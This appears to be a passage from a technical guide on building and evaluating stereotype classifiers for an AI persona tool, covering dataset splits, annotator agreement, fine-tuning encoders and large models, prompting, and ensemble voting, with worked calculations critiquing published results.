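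There are 865 gender and profession stereotypes and almost as many neutral sentences, 896. In MGSD, a StereoSet stereotype normally comes with one anti-stereotype and one unrelated text, so a neutral class containing both would be about twice as large. The most likely explanation is that the team dropped the unrelated texts and used the anti-stereotypes as neutral examples. If so, Persona-L's classifiers were trained on a neutral class made up mostly of sentences that contradict a stereotype about a gender or a job, with few plain descriptions of people.

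There were even fewer neutral sentences about Down syndrome. Any that mentioned the condition almost certainly came from the 30 seeds and GPT-4's 500 additions, and the team doesn't report how many of those were neutral. A classifier trained on too few neutral examples can treat the words "Down syndrome" as sufficient evidence of a stereotype. The team reports that the finished detector sometimes flagged neutral persona sentences as Down syndrome stereotypes.

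### What a kappa of 0.775 means

Fleiss' kappa is a version of the measure for more than two annotators. The example below uses the Persona-L seeds, for which the team reports 90 annotations, 40 "stereotype" and 50 "neutral". The individual votes are a reconstruction that fits these totals.

| Number of sentences | Votes for stereotype | Votes for neutral | Share of annotator pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
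| 11 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

Three annotators form three pairs. If all three choose the same label, every pair agrees. If one dissents, only one pair out of three does. The observed agreement is the average over all 30 sentences:

P = (25 × 1 + 5 × 1/3) / 30 = 0.889

Chance agreement depends on how often the annotators used each label. Two people who picked labels at random in these proportions would both say "stereotype" with probability (40/90)² and both say "neutral" with probability (50/90)²:

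Pₑ = (40/90)² + (50/90)² = 0.506

Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.889 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.775

The result matches the published figure, and with these totals only five disagreements between the annotators can produce it. Each further disagreement would have lowered kappa by 0.045, so a sixth would have made it 0.73. The figure supports the claim that the annotators mostly agreed on these seeds, but 30 sentences are too few for the second decimal to mean much.

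Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose the annotators had again split on five sentences but had chosen "stereotype" only 9 times out of 90. Observed agreement would still be 0.889, but chance agreement would rise to 0.82, because annotators who nearly always choose "neutral" will usually match. Kappa would drop to 0.38. Seeds that are roughly half stereotypes therefore tend to give a higher kappa than real text, where most sentences are harmless. The Persona-L seeds were probably also easy to judge, because a belief from a list of myths is a recognised stereotype. Agreement on them is therefore weak evidence that the same people would agree on sentences such as "Anna works in a bakery and is always cheerful."

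### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Developers set aside part of their data to test how the classifier handles sentences it hasn't learned from. This only works if the test sentences differ enough from the training sentences, and generated sentences can be too similar even when no two are identical.

Suppose one seed is "People with Down syndrome are always happy." GPT-4 might rewrite it as "Individuals with Down syndrome are happy all the time" and "Those with Down syndrome never seem to be sad." If the first goes into the training set and the second into the test set, the classifier only needs to recognise a paraphrase of a training sentence. It can classify the test sentence correctly without learning anything that would help it detect a different stereotype, such as the belief that adults with Down syndrome can't live independently.

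Persona-L's data includes 500 sentences generated from 30 seeds, or about 17 per seed. About a tenth of the dataset went into the test set. If the team split the data at random, virtually every test sentence would have had others from the same seed in the training set, about 15 on average. The team describes no step to keep sentences from the same seed together. It attributes the detector's F1 of 99% for Down syndrome stereotypes to their distinctive wording, but a score that high is also about what one would expect from a test with this overlap.

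MGSD and EMGSD have a milder version of the problem. Their creators used 80% of the texts for training and 20% for testing, balanced by category, but don't mention keeping the three texts from one item together. With a random split, about 96% of test texts from complete sets of three would have at least one sibling in training (1 − 0.2²). These siblings have different labels, however, so memorising helps much less than it does with paraphrases of a seed, which normally share the seed's label. For example, a model that memorised "The commander is friendly" as neutral would be wrong if it gave the stereotype "The commander is sharp" the same answer.

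The remedy is to split the seeds before splitting the sentences:

1. Give every seed a number and record that number with each sentence generated from it.
2. Assign whole seeds to training or testing, keeping the themes and labels balanced. Seeds that express the same belief in different words should go to the same side.
3. Place every generated sentence on the same side as its seed.

With 30 seeds, it is better to divide them into five groups of six and train five times, testing on a different group each time, than to reserve only six seeds for testing. A single test set with one stereotype and one neutral sentence from each theme would yield about 100 test sentences, but they would represent only three stereotypes, so one unusually easy belief could distort the result. With five groups, every seed is tested once, and the developer can report results for each belief as well as an average.

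The same procedure works for benchmarks if the developer treats each StereoSet item, or each EMGSD stereotype with its two rewritten versions, as a seed. If the developer no longer knows which seed produced which sentence, software can group sentences with similar wording or meaning, though a person should check the groups.

Splitting by seed still puts sentences written by GPT-4 in both the training and test sets. GPT-4 may use certain phrases more often in its stereotypes and others more often in its neutral sentences, and a classifier can learn those. A stricter method is to split by source, training on one collection and testing on another. Wu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on StereoSet alone correctly labelled 81% of StereoSet's test texts but 60% of those from CrowS-Pairs. Some of that gap comes from the different mix of labels in CrowS-Pairs, which has no profession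 stereotypes, but the lower figure is still a better estimate of how a detector will perform on unfamiliar text. For Persona-L, splitting by source would mean testing on sentences that neither the team nor its GPT-4 prompts had produced as training examples.

### Sentences that people really wrote

For disability, *AUTALIC* (2024) contains 2,400 sentences about autism from real conversations on Reddit, with labels for whether they are ableist towards autistic people. The annotators were trained and had backgrounds in neurodiversity, the view of conditions such as autism as part of normal human variation.

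Each sentence comes with its surrounding text. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), a later work that includes the dataset, reports 2,014 sentences that came immediately before a labelled one and 2,400 that came after. In one example from that work, a sentence is hard to judge by itself, but the text around it shows that the writer is referring to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. Synthetic datasets seldom contain such cases, because when GPT-4 is asked for a stereotype, it produces a sentence in which the stereotype is easy to see.

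The team also published every annotator's label, not just the majority's choice. Persona-L's description gives only a total and a kappa, so other researchers can't tell which five seeds the annotators disagreed on. Those five would be the most useful to discuss before writing 500 more sentences. With individual labels, a developer can leave disputed sentences out of training, give them less weight, or train the classifier to be less certain about them.

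Real text takes far longer to collect and label, and stereotypes may be so rare in it that annotators read hundreds of harmless sentences to find a few. Reddit users insult each other, and AUTALIC includes slurs and references to violence, while personas written by language models are polite and usually too cheerful. A classifier trained only on Reddit posts might therefore miss the stereotype in a persona in which a woman with Down syndrome loves everyone she meets. An insult can also be ableist without generalising about anyone, so adding AUTALIC's ableist sentences to a stereotype class would mix in sentences that aren't stereotypes.

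Synthetic sentences are still useful for covering known beliefs quickly and for producing matched pairs in which only the stereotype changes. They are least useful for testing. The best test material for a persona tool is the tool's own output, labelled by people who know the group. The Persona-L team came close to having this. In their interviews, ten caregivers and specialists read persona responses and pointed out stereotypes themselves, then judged the detector's flags and suggested better wording. This method would yield few labelled sentences, but they would come from the text the detector has to classify.

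### A procedure for adding a group

A developer who wants to add a group to an existing detector could proceed in this order:

1. **Collect the beliefs.** Ask members of the group and people close to them which stereotypes they meet, and add beliefs from advocacy organisations. Include flattering ones.
2. **Write matched seeds.** For each belief, write a stereotype about the group, a sentence applying it to one person, and at least two neutral sentences that name the group, one of them a plain description of someone's day.
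3. **Label them independently.** Give the seeds to at least three people, including members of the group, without revealing the intended labels. Calculate kappa, discuss the disagreements, clarify the instructions and keep every individual label.
4. **Split the seeds.** Decide which beliefs are for training and which for testing before generating anything.
5. **Generate and check.** Ask a language model for variants of each training seed, vary the length and style, and have a person read every result. Remove near-duplicates and sentences whose label has changed.
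6. **Collect a real test set.** Take sentences from the system that the detector will check, including many that mention the group harmlessly, and have people label them in context. Keep all of them out of training.
7. **Publish the counts.** Report the number of sentences for each label, source and side of the split, with a separate figure for neutral sentences that name the new group, and make sure the totals add up.

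## Choosing and fine-tuning a classifier

A developer with labelled sentences has three main options. The first is to fine-tune a small encoder, as the Persona-L team did. The second is to fine-tune a language model with billions of weights. The third is to prompt a language model for a judgement in words, without further training, and keep the labelled sentences for testing. Fine-tuning works much the same way for small and large models.

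### One training step

Suppose the training set contains "Anna has Down syndrome, works in a bakery and is always cheerful", labelled as a disability stereotype. Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of rarer words, and puts a special marker at the start. It then replaces each token with its number in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary of ALBERT-v2, the encoder King and colleagues chose, has 30,000 entries.

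In a standard-sized BERT, the encoder turns each token into a list of 768 values and passes the lists through 12 layers. Each layer updates every token's list with information from the other tokens, so the final list for "cheerful" also reflects "always" and "Down syndrome".

The classifier needs a single list, h, for the whole sentence. For encoders, Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, use the list for the marker at the start, which is the usual practice. For larger language models, they average the lists of all tokens, which worked better in their experiments than using the last token's list.

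The classification layer then computes a raw score for each label:

z = Wh + b

W has one row of 768 weights per label and b has one number per label, so a detector with four labels adds 3,076 adjustable numbers to the encoder. These numbers start out random. Softmax turns the earlier raw scores for Anna's sentence into probabilities of 0.64 for disability, 0.24 for neutral, 0.09 for profession and 0.03 for gender.

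Training compares these scores with the correct label through a number called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −ln(score of the correct label)

The loss for Anna's sentence is −ln(0.64), or about 0.44. It would be 1.44 if the annotators had chosen "neutral" and 3.44 if they had chosen "gender", because the loss grows quickly when the model gives the correct label a very low score. A model that gave all four labels 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39 on every sentence, which is roughly the loss at the start of training.

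The loss also determines how the model should change. For each label, the slope of the loss is the score minus its target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Here the slopes are −0.36 for disability, +0.24 for neutral, +0.09 for profession and +0.03 for gender. Training moves each raw score against its slope, so disability goes up and the others go down, with neutral falling most because it has the highest score of the wrong labels. Software works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the loss, and an optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly.

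The Persona-L team used the optimiser AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's step to its recent slopes and pulls weights gently towards zero. They updated the model after each batch of 16 sentences, based on the batch's average loss. With 16,139 training sentences, one pass through the data (an epoch) took 1,009 steps, and their three epochs took about 3,000.

Fine-tuning has to adjust the encoder's weights in small steps, because large ones can destroy what it learned in pretraining. King and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls step size, to 0.00002. Shejole and Bhattacharyya chose from nine learning rates, four training lengths and three batch sizes for their encoders, for a total of 108 possible combinations.

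### When to stop

A model that trains for too long starts to memorise its training sentences. The loss on those sentences keeps falling, but the loss on other sentences begins to rise. Developers therefore measure the loss on a separate validation set after every epoch. If the validation loss goes from 0.52 to 0.41 to 0.44 to 0.49, they keep the version from the second epoch. This method is called early stopping. Most developers wait for one or two bad checks before they stop training, since a single increase may be noise.

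The validation set has to be separate from the test set. Otherwise the developer picks the version that happens to suit the test sentences, and the final score is too high. StereoDetect has 903 sentences for validation and 1,850 for testing. Persona-L is published with only training and test sets, so anyone who reuses it should take validation sentences from the training set and keep all sentences from one seed in the same set.

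### Rare labels

In Persona-L's published label counts, only 34 of 1,795 sentences (1.9%) are Down syndrome stereotypes. If the training set has the same mix, about three in four batches of 16 contain none. The model can reach a low average loss while learning very little about this label.

Class weighting multiplies each sentence's loss by a weight that is larger for rare labels. A common choice is the total number of sentences divided by the number of labels times the size of the class. For Persona-L's mix it gives these weights:

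| Label | Sentences | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 896 | 0.50 |
| Profession stereotype | 647 | 0.69 |
| Gender stereotype | 218 | 2.06 |
| Down syndrome stereotype | 34 | 13.20 |

When the classifier gives the correct label a score of 0.64 on a Down syndrome stereotype, the loss is now 5.8 instead of 0.44. A mistake on this label counts 26 times as much as the same mistake on a neutral sentence.

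Weighting usually raises recall for the rare label and lowers its precision. Lower precision is a risk for Persona-L, whose detector already flags some neutral sentences as Down syndrome stereotypes. A wrong label on a rare sentence also counts 26 times as much, and calibration gets worse because the scores no longer reflect how common each label is. Developers can also try the square roots of the weights, which reduce the ratio from 26 to about 5, and compare precision and recall for both options on the validation set. With either option, they would still need new sentences, because giving more weight to 300 paraphrases of the same few beliefs doesn't teach the model about other beliefs.

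### Small encoders

The popular encoders differ mainly in how their makers pretrained or compressed them:

- RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but trained for longer on about ten times as much text.
- ELECTRA got feedback on every word in a sentence during pretraining, while BERT got it only on the roughly 15% of words that its task selected.
- DeBERTa keeps a word's meaning and its position in separate lists, which helps it to use word order.
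- DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers and learned to imitate BERT's predictions, which makes it faster and slightly less accurate.

The choice of encoder makes little difference on the EMGSD collection. King and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders to separate stereotypes from everything else. BERT had a macro-F1 of 82.8%, ALBERT-v2 81.5% and DistilBERT 80.6%. Each score is a single result, and another random start could change it a little.

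The researchers chose ALBERT-v2 for its small size and low emissions. It has 11.7 million weights, against about 110 million in BERT, and took about two hours to train. They report that training it emitted nearly 200 times less CO2 than training BERT, but their own table lists 2.88 and 270.68 grams, a factor of 94. Even that gap is hard to explain by the model alone, and a difference in hardware is a more likely reason. ALBERT saves memory by using one set of weights for all 12 layers, but it still has to compute every layer, so it needs about as much calculation as BERT. It suits devices with little memory but is unlikely to cut electricity use by 99%.

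### Fine-tuning larger models

Shejole and Bhattacharyya compared encoders with models of 7 to 9 billion weights on the five labels of StereoDetect.

Adjusting billions of weights needs a lot of memory, so they used a method called QLoRA, which stores the original weights at 4 bits each and leaves them unchanged. A model with 9 billion weights then takes up about 4.5 gigabytes instead of 18 at the usual 16 bits, plus working memory for training. Training adjusts only small additional matrices. In a model that works with lists of 4,096 values, a full square weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. QLoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many.

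| Model | Method | Macro-F1, five labels | F1, stereotype label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Fine-tuned | 84.6% | 57.8% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Fine-tuned | 87.0% | 71.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 92.0% | 85.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 94.3% | 89.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuned | 94.6% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted, six examples | 55.3% | 55.4% |
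| Gemma-2-9B | Prompted, six examples | 52.1% | 56.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Prompted, no examples | 28.5% | 25.4% |

Gemma-2-9B beats RoBERTa-large by 3.4 points in macro-F1 and by almost 10 points on the stereotype label alone. The macro-F1 gap is smaller because the average includes labels that are easy to classify. On the three labels other than stereotype and anti-stereotype, BERT-large averages about 96% and Gemma-2-9B about 98%.

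The difficult part is telling stereotypes such as "Software developers are nerdy" from anti-stereotypes such as "Historians are athletic", which takes knowledge of the society. Larger models do this better, probably because they were trained on far more text.

Larger models don't have this advantage on every dataset. Tomar and colleagues trained models to answer only whether a sentence contains a stereotype. RoBERTa-large reached a macro-F1 of 89.6%, compared with 84.9% to 86.1% for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their 5,012 sentences come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and include few deliberate anti-stereotypes, so knowledge of society may matter less. A developer should therefore try a large encoder such as RoBERTa-large first and move to a bigger model only if the errors resemble the historian example.

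### Prompted models and doubtful labels

A prompted model needs no training sentences, but published results look poor. In tests by King and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 68.1% on EMGSD and GPT-4o had 64.8%, well below the fine-tuned encoders. On StereoDetect, small open models scored between 28% and 55%, depending on the model and the prompt. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

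It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from ability. The encoders were trained on about 45,800 sentences with EMGSD's labels, while GPT-4.1 was only asked whether the sentence "reflects a stereotype", with no definition or examples. That question gives no way to infer EMGSD's labeling conventions, which count "LGBTQ people are unique" as neutral and a sentence about a Togolese criminal stealing money as a stereotype.

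Such a disagreement could lower a model's score substantially. EMGSD is 34.1% stereotypes, 33.1% "neutral" texts and 32.8% nonsense. Suppose a model flagged every stereotype and also every neutral text, since many of these still generalise about a group, and passed only the nonsense. It would have perfect recall for stereotypes, 51% precision and a macro-F1 of 67%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's. The published scores don't show whether GPT-4.1 behaved like this, but its score is compatible with a model that recognises every stereotype and uses a broader definition than the dataset's.

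On the LGBTQ+ sentences, where GPT-4 wrote the neutral and nonsense versions, GPT-4.1 scored 58.3% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 64.5%. This also suggests that the test doesn't measure only ability.

The errors that Shejole and Bhattacharyya publish include both clear mistakes and debatable cases. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly called "Males are weak and can't pick anything up" a common stereotype about men. It also labelled "Japanese like tacos" neutral where the dataset has "anti-stereotype", and many people would agree with the model. The paper's prompt without examples wrongly defined a stereotype as a belief "prevalent in science" instead of in society. This probably made little difference, because Llama's F1 for stereotypes was no better with the two prompts that had the correct wording.

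Some low scores show only that a model failed to handle the format. Tomar and colleagues gave small models two answer options and took the one the model gave the higher probability. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had a macro-F1 of 32% on StereoSet sentences, about the same as a model that gave every sentence the same answer, which would get 33% if both labels were equally common. With five examples, Llama-3-8B reached 69%. It can't have learned much about society from five sentences, so its first score must have understated what it had already learned. Fine-tuned encoders still did much better, with RoBERTa-large at 91%.

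A developer can find out which explanation applies by collecting perhaps 200 sentences that the prompted model labels differently from the dataset, and asking several people to label them without seeing either answer. If people agree with the model in half the cases, the dataset needs to be corrected before anyone uses it to choose a classifier. The same people should also check some sentences for which the two labels match, because both can be wrong.

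### Training on bias and stereotypes together

Tomar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model detects bias better if it also learns to detect stereotypes. Three annotators labelled each of the 5,012 sentences in their dataset, StereoBias, as biased or not and as stereotypical or not. Bias here means unfair treatment or judgement of a person, group or idea. Agreement was higher for stereotypes (kappa 0.77) than for bias (0.62). Some labels are debatable. For example, "Women don't know how to drive" is labelled as a stereotype but not as bias.

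In joint training, one encoder feeds two classification layers, one for each question. Both losses adjust the encoder, so what it learns from one question can help with the other. The researchers also tried a single layer with four labels, one for each combination of answers.

With two layers, RoBERTa-large's macro-F1 rose from 74.1% to 77.4% for bias but fell from 89.6% to 89.1% for stereotypes. The other encoders also improved on bias, while their stereotype scores moved by about a point in either direction. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B improved on both questions, Mistral by more than three points on stereotypes, but Gemma-7B got slightly worse on both. Joint training may therefore help or hurt a classifier meant only to detect stereotypes.

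The researchers attribute the gains on bias detection to the close link between bias and stereotypes. To check this, they paired bias detection with sentiment analysis instead, using another bias dataset, ToxicBias.

| Encoder | Bias alone | With sentiment | With stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.3% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 55.4% | 59.6% | 61.0% |
| BERT-large | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.1% |

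Adding stereotype detection as a second task helped more than adding sentiment analysis in all three cases, but sentiment analysis alone produced between 45% and 76% of the gain from stereotype detection. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any related second task, so the link between bias and stereotypes explains only part of it.

A persona tool could still use two classification layers, because it has to assess both claims about groups and the treatment of individuals. It could then report the two separately, provided its developers define the layers more clearly than StereoBias does.

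### Scoring the wording

The questions about wording that Görge and colleagues put to a language model, their linguistic indicators, offer a middle route between prompting and training. The answers go into the weighted sum that gives the stereotype score:

score = β₀ + β₁A₁ + … + βₙAₙ

Each A is 1 if an answer applies and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is a weight fitted to the human scores. Whether the sentence names a whole group has the largest effect. The researchers dropped the question about words that mark something as typical or exceptional because its fitted weight had the wrong sign. This was probably due to a lack of examples.

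The method depends on the language model answering correctly. Llama-3.3-70B matched the human annotators on 81% of the answers and GPT-4 on 83%, while smaller models did clearly worse on the questions about behaviour and traits. A typical mistake was to judge the whole sentence when asked only whether the word for the group was negative, so models tended to label a neutral word negative if the sentence was insulting.

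On 483 new sentences, the automatic score differed from the human score by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error is small partly because most scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If they were spread evenly over that range, always guessing 0.5 would give an average error of 0.10.

The formula's score also doesn't depend on content. It is 0.629 both for the claim that Black people don't get into nature much and for the claim that they are all thugs. The human scores are 0.608 for the first claim and 0.537 for the second. Few readers would score the milder claim higher, so the human scores are an unreliable target.

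Görge and colleagues later built the score into their filter for web pages, news and Wikipedia. The filter first uses a word list to select sentences that mention a group. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, marks possible stereotypes, and Llama-3.3-70B then answers the questions about wording, plus a new one about the sentiment of the claim. The filter removes sentences that score above a threshold.

On their 134 annotated sentences of real text, the scoring step raised accuracy from 68.7% to 79.9% and macro-F1 from 65.6% to 72.0%, compared with 55.7% for the fine-tuned ALBERT classifier. The figures with scoring are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold, 0.69, using the same sentences. On a second sample of 150 sentences about age, all marked by the first step, the best threshold was 0.63 and macro-F1 was only 60.1%. This sample was harder because it contained no sentences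 that were easy to rule out.

In the full run, the filter removed 2.6% of sentences with a gender word, 3.4% of those with an age word and 7.8% of those with a religious word. "He" and "she" appear in sentences about anything, but a writer who mentions Muslims or Christians is usually writing about them, and generalisations are more likely in sentences about a group. The difference in removal rates therefore doesn't show that religions are stereotyped three times as often as genders in the corpus.

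### Predicting how many people see a stereotype

A classifier with fixed labels hides disagreement between annotators. In GSI:detect, a task in the 2026 edition of EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, systems had to predict this disagreement. Four annotators judged whether each of 1,010 short Italian texts contained a gender stereotype, and the target was the share who said yes (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). In a second part of the task, systems had to identify the kind of stereotype, such as role, personality or competence.

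This share measures agreement among annotators, not severity. A mild cliché that all four notice scores 1, while a nastier but subtler remark that two of them miss scores 0.5.

Greco, La Quatra and colleagues (2026), in *StereoBusters at GSI:detect*, entered with prompted open models and tried two methods. The first used a single model to estimate the share directly. The second used the combination of model and prompt that best imitated each annotator, then averaged the four yes-or-no answers. The second method did better on the 200 development texts but worse on the 810 test texts. They had chosen among 32 combinations for each annotator, so some of the chosen combinations probably fit only the development texts.

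The team came second in the main task, scoring 0.626 without examples in the prompt and 0.645 with them. In the second part, it came first without examples and third with them.

Their development results also show how much a score depends on who wrote the labels. The researchers used one simple prompt to get a single answer per text from Gemma-3-27B, then compared those answers with each annotator's labels. Macro-F1 was 68% against one annotator and 78% against another. The model's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from the annotators' labels.

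Labruna (2026), in *Tiz at GSI:detect*, combined prompting with training. For each of the six kinds of stereotype, a language model wrote a short analysis of the text and used it to give a score from 1 to 10. A small neural network then learned to predict the four annotators' answers from these scores. This needs far less training data than fine-tuning an encoder, because the network only combines a few scores.

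The best version scored 0.832 on a small part of the development data, where the score is 1 / (1 + mean squared error), so its mean squared error was 0.20. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25 and a score of at least 0.8, so the system was at best slightly better than that. The official results must use a different scale, because otherwise a constant answer of 0.5 would have beaten the second-place system.

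Predicting the share of readers who would see a stereotype makes sense for a persona tool. "Two in four readers would probably see a stereotype here" gives a designer more to think about than a flag, and it better reflects how readers may disagree about a sentence like the one about Anna. But four annotators are too few to represent the public or people with Down syndrome.

### Cost, privacy, stability and adaptability

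Computing time hardly matters with any of the three options for a single persona of 20 sentences, but it matters a great deal in a large filter. If a prompted model handled one sentence at a time and took one second for each, the half-million sentences with gender words would take almost six days. A small encoder can process many sentences per second on ordinary hardware. Fine-tuning a model with billions of weights usually requires a data-centre graphics processor, such as the Nvidia A100 and A40 that Shejole and Bhattacharyya used. For both kinds of fine-tuning, though, the biggest expense is likely to be labelling thousands of sentences.

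Models that run on the developer's own machines are better for privacy. An encoder can easily run locally, and so can an open language model if the hardware is good enough. A hosted model requires sending every sentence to an outside provider. That is harmless when the sentences are about invented people, but designers may paste in notes from interviews with real people who have disabilities.

A fine-tuned model with fixed weights gives the same sentence the same score next year, which auditors need to compare results over time. The provider of a hosted model, however, can change or withdraw it. Prompted models can also be very sensitive to wording. When Greco and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B to reason step by step before answering, its agreement with one annotator fell from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.01. Developers who use a prompt should record its exact text and the model version, and repeat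 their tests whenever either changes.

Prompting is by far the easiest method to adapt. To add a group or count praise as a stereotype, a developer rewrites a few lines of the prompt, while a fine-tuned model needs new labelled sentences and another round of training. Both methods need new test sentences.

A current language model, given a written definition and some examples, looks like the better starting point for Persona-L's disability label, which has little training data, most of it synthetic. A fine-tuned encoder is more attractive for gender and profession, which have thousands of labelled sentences, and for any audit that has to be repeatable.

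## Combining several classifiers into an ensemble

An ensemble runs each sentence through several fine-tuned encoders and combines their outputs, which can reduce errors if the models make different mistakes. Persona-L's detector combines three models this way, but its published scores suggest that they made largely the same mistakes.

### Votes, averages and weights

In majority voting, each model votes for its highest-scoring label, and the label with the most votes wins. *FIBER* (2026), a study on detecting machine-written text, applies this rule to 14 detectors as a baseline. It classifies a text as machine-written only if more than half of the detectors do, so a 7–7 tie counts as human-written. Three models can't tie when there are two labels, but they can when there are four, because each model can vote for a different one. The developer then needs a rule for breaking ties.

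Averaging takes the mean of the models' softmax scores for each label and picks the label with the highest mean, so more confident models have more influence. Weighted voting counts each model's vote, giving more weight to models that did better on validation sentences.

These methods can give three different answers for one sentence. Suppose three models score "Like most women with Down syndrome, Anna is happiest in a simple cleaning job" as follows (the scores and weights are invented):

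| Model | Neutral | Gender | Profession | Disability | Vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Gender | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.41 | Gender | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.42 | Profession | 3 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.41 | | |

Majority voting picks gender by two votes to one, and weighted voting picks profession by three points to two. Averaging picks disability, which all three models ranked a close second. Averaging gives the most sensible answer here because it uses the second-ranked labels, which voting ignores.

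A weight of 3 is unusually large. For independent models that choose between two labels, the best weight is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. By this formula, model C's weight would be justified if it were right 81% of the time and the other two 62%. Models fine-tuned on the same data rarely differ that much in accuracy.

### How Persona-L combines its models

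Wu and colleagues, the Persona-L team, fine-tuned four encoders on the same sentences. They left out DistilBERT because its accuracy was only 68%, compared with 78% for RoBERTa, 80% for DeBERTa and 83% for ELECTRA. Leaving it out probably made little difference. In the two-label case, the formula gives DistilBERT a weight of 0.75 and the others 1.27, 1.39 and 1.59. RoBERTa and DeBERTa together (2.65) would outweigh ELECTRA and DistilBERT (2.34), so DistilBERT's vote could never change the result.

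The remaining three models vote. If all of them choose neutral, the sentence gets no flag. If at least two choose the same stereotype label, the sentence gets that label. The system also averages the models' softmax scores for each predicted label and uses the result as its confidence score.

No sentence could get two stereotype labels under this rule, because that would take four votes. But the interface flags one sentence for both Down syndrome and gender, and the team built a separate GPT-4 function to explain such combinations, so the system must use a looser rule. The team writes that when stereotype labels "dominate the votes", the ensemble includes every stereotype label with "significant support". Perhaps a single vote is enough once most of the votes are for some stereotype. The table compares the two readings.

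| Votes | Two votes needed | One vote enough if most are for stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Down syndrome, Down syndrome, gender | Down syndrome | Down syndrome and gender |
| Down syndrome, gender, neutral | No label passes | Down syndrome and gender |
| Down syndrome, gender, profession | No label passes | All three |
| Down syndrome, neutral, neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

The published description doesn't cover a three-way split. According to it, the averaged scores reduce the influence of weak or conflicting predictions, but it gives no threshold. A designer would naturally take a double flag to mean that the detector had found two stereotypes, not that its models disagreed. It is also unclear how the team scored double flags in testing, since each test sentence has only one correct label.

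### Whether the ensemble helped

The ensemble's accuracy was 82.06%, better than the 80.3% average of its three members but about a percentage point below ELECTRA alone. The team still describes the ensemble's results as the most balanced.

If the models had made their mistakes independently, voting would have helped far more. Take three models with these accuracies that choose between two labels. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly one is wrong:

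P = (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.83) + (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.17) + (0.78 × 0.20 × 0.83) + (0.22 × 0.80 × 0.83) = 0.90

With four labels the figure could be even higher, because two wrong models may choose different labels and leave the right one in contention.

The accuracy also suggests that the test set had 1,795 examples, the sum of the label counts, rather than the stated 1,769. An accuracy of 82.06% matches 1,473 correct answers out of 1,795, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,769 gives that percentage. The ensemble therefore made 322 errors, compared with about 180 if its models had made independent errors.

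The three models made roughly 1,059 errors in total. If the ensemble was close to a plain majority vote, at least two models were wrong on each of the 322 sentences it misclassified. Those sentences would then account for at least 644 of the individual errors, or 61%. If the models erred independently, only about 35% of their errors would fall on sentences that at least two of them got wrong.

Some of this overlap comes from the test labels. When a test sentence is mislabeled, every model that classifies it sensibly is marked wrong, so combining good models cannot remove the error. The label "gender stereotype" for a grandmother with wise words is probably an example.

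The training labels have a similar effect, because all three encoders learned from the same sentences and could pick up the same bad rules, such as treating any unflattering remark about a worker as a stereotype. If all the models have learned such a rule, voting won't correct it. Shejole and Bhattacharyya tried two published detectors trained on data from the same family. One labelled "My dog is cute" a gender stereotype and the other flagged "Man went to the mosque", though two examples are weak evidence.

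It is harder to say whether the ensemble was really worse than ELECTRA. With 1,795 test sentences, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 82% is about 1.8 points either way, so a gap of one point could easily be chance. But this margin ignores the fact that both systems classified the same sentences. McNemar's test uses that fact by counting only the sentences that one system got right and the other got wrong:

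χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of sentences that only ELECTRA got right, and c is the number that only the ensemble got right. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The published accuracies imply that b − c is about 17, but it could be anywhere from 8 to 25 because ELECTRA's accuracy is rounded. With b = 60 and c = 43, χ² would be 2.8 and the gap could be due to chance. With b = 40 and c = 23, χ² would be 4.6 and ELECTRA would be significantly better. The team could settle the question by publishing both counts.

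Even a significant result would apply only to these trained models, because retraining with a different random seed could change their ranking. Still, the published scores give no reason to expect the ensemble to be more accurate than ELECTRA, which needs about a third as much computation.

### From an average score to a confidence

A designer who sees a 90% confidence score next to a Persona-L flag will assume that about nine in ten such flags are right. To check this, a developer can collect 100 flags with scores near 90% and have people judge them. If only 75 are right, the detector is overconfident.

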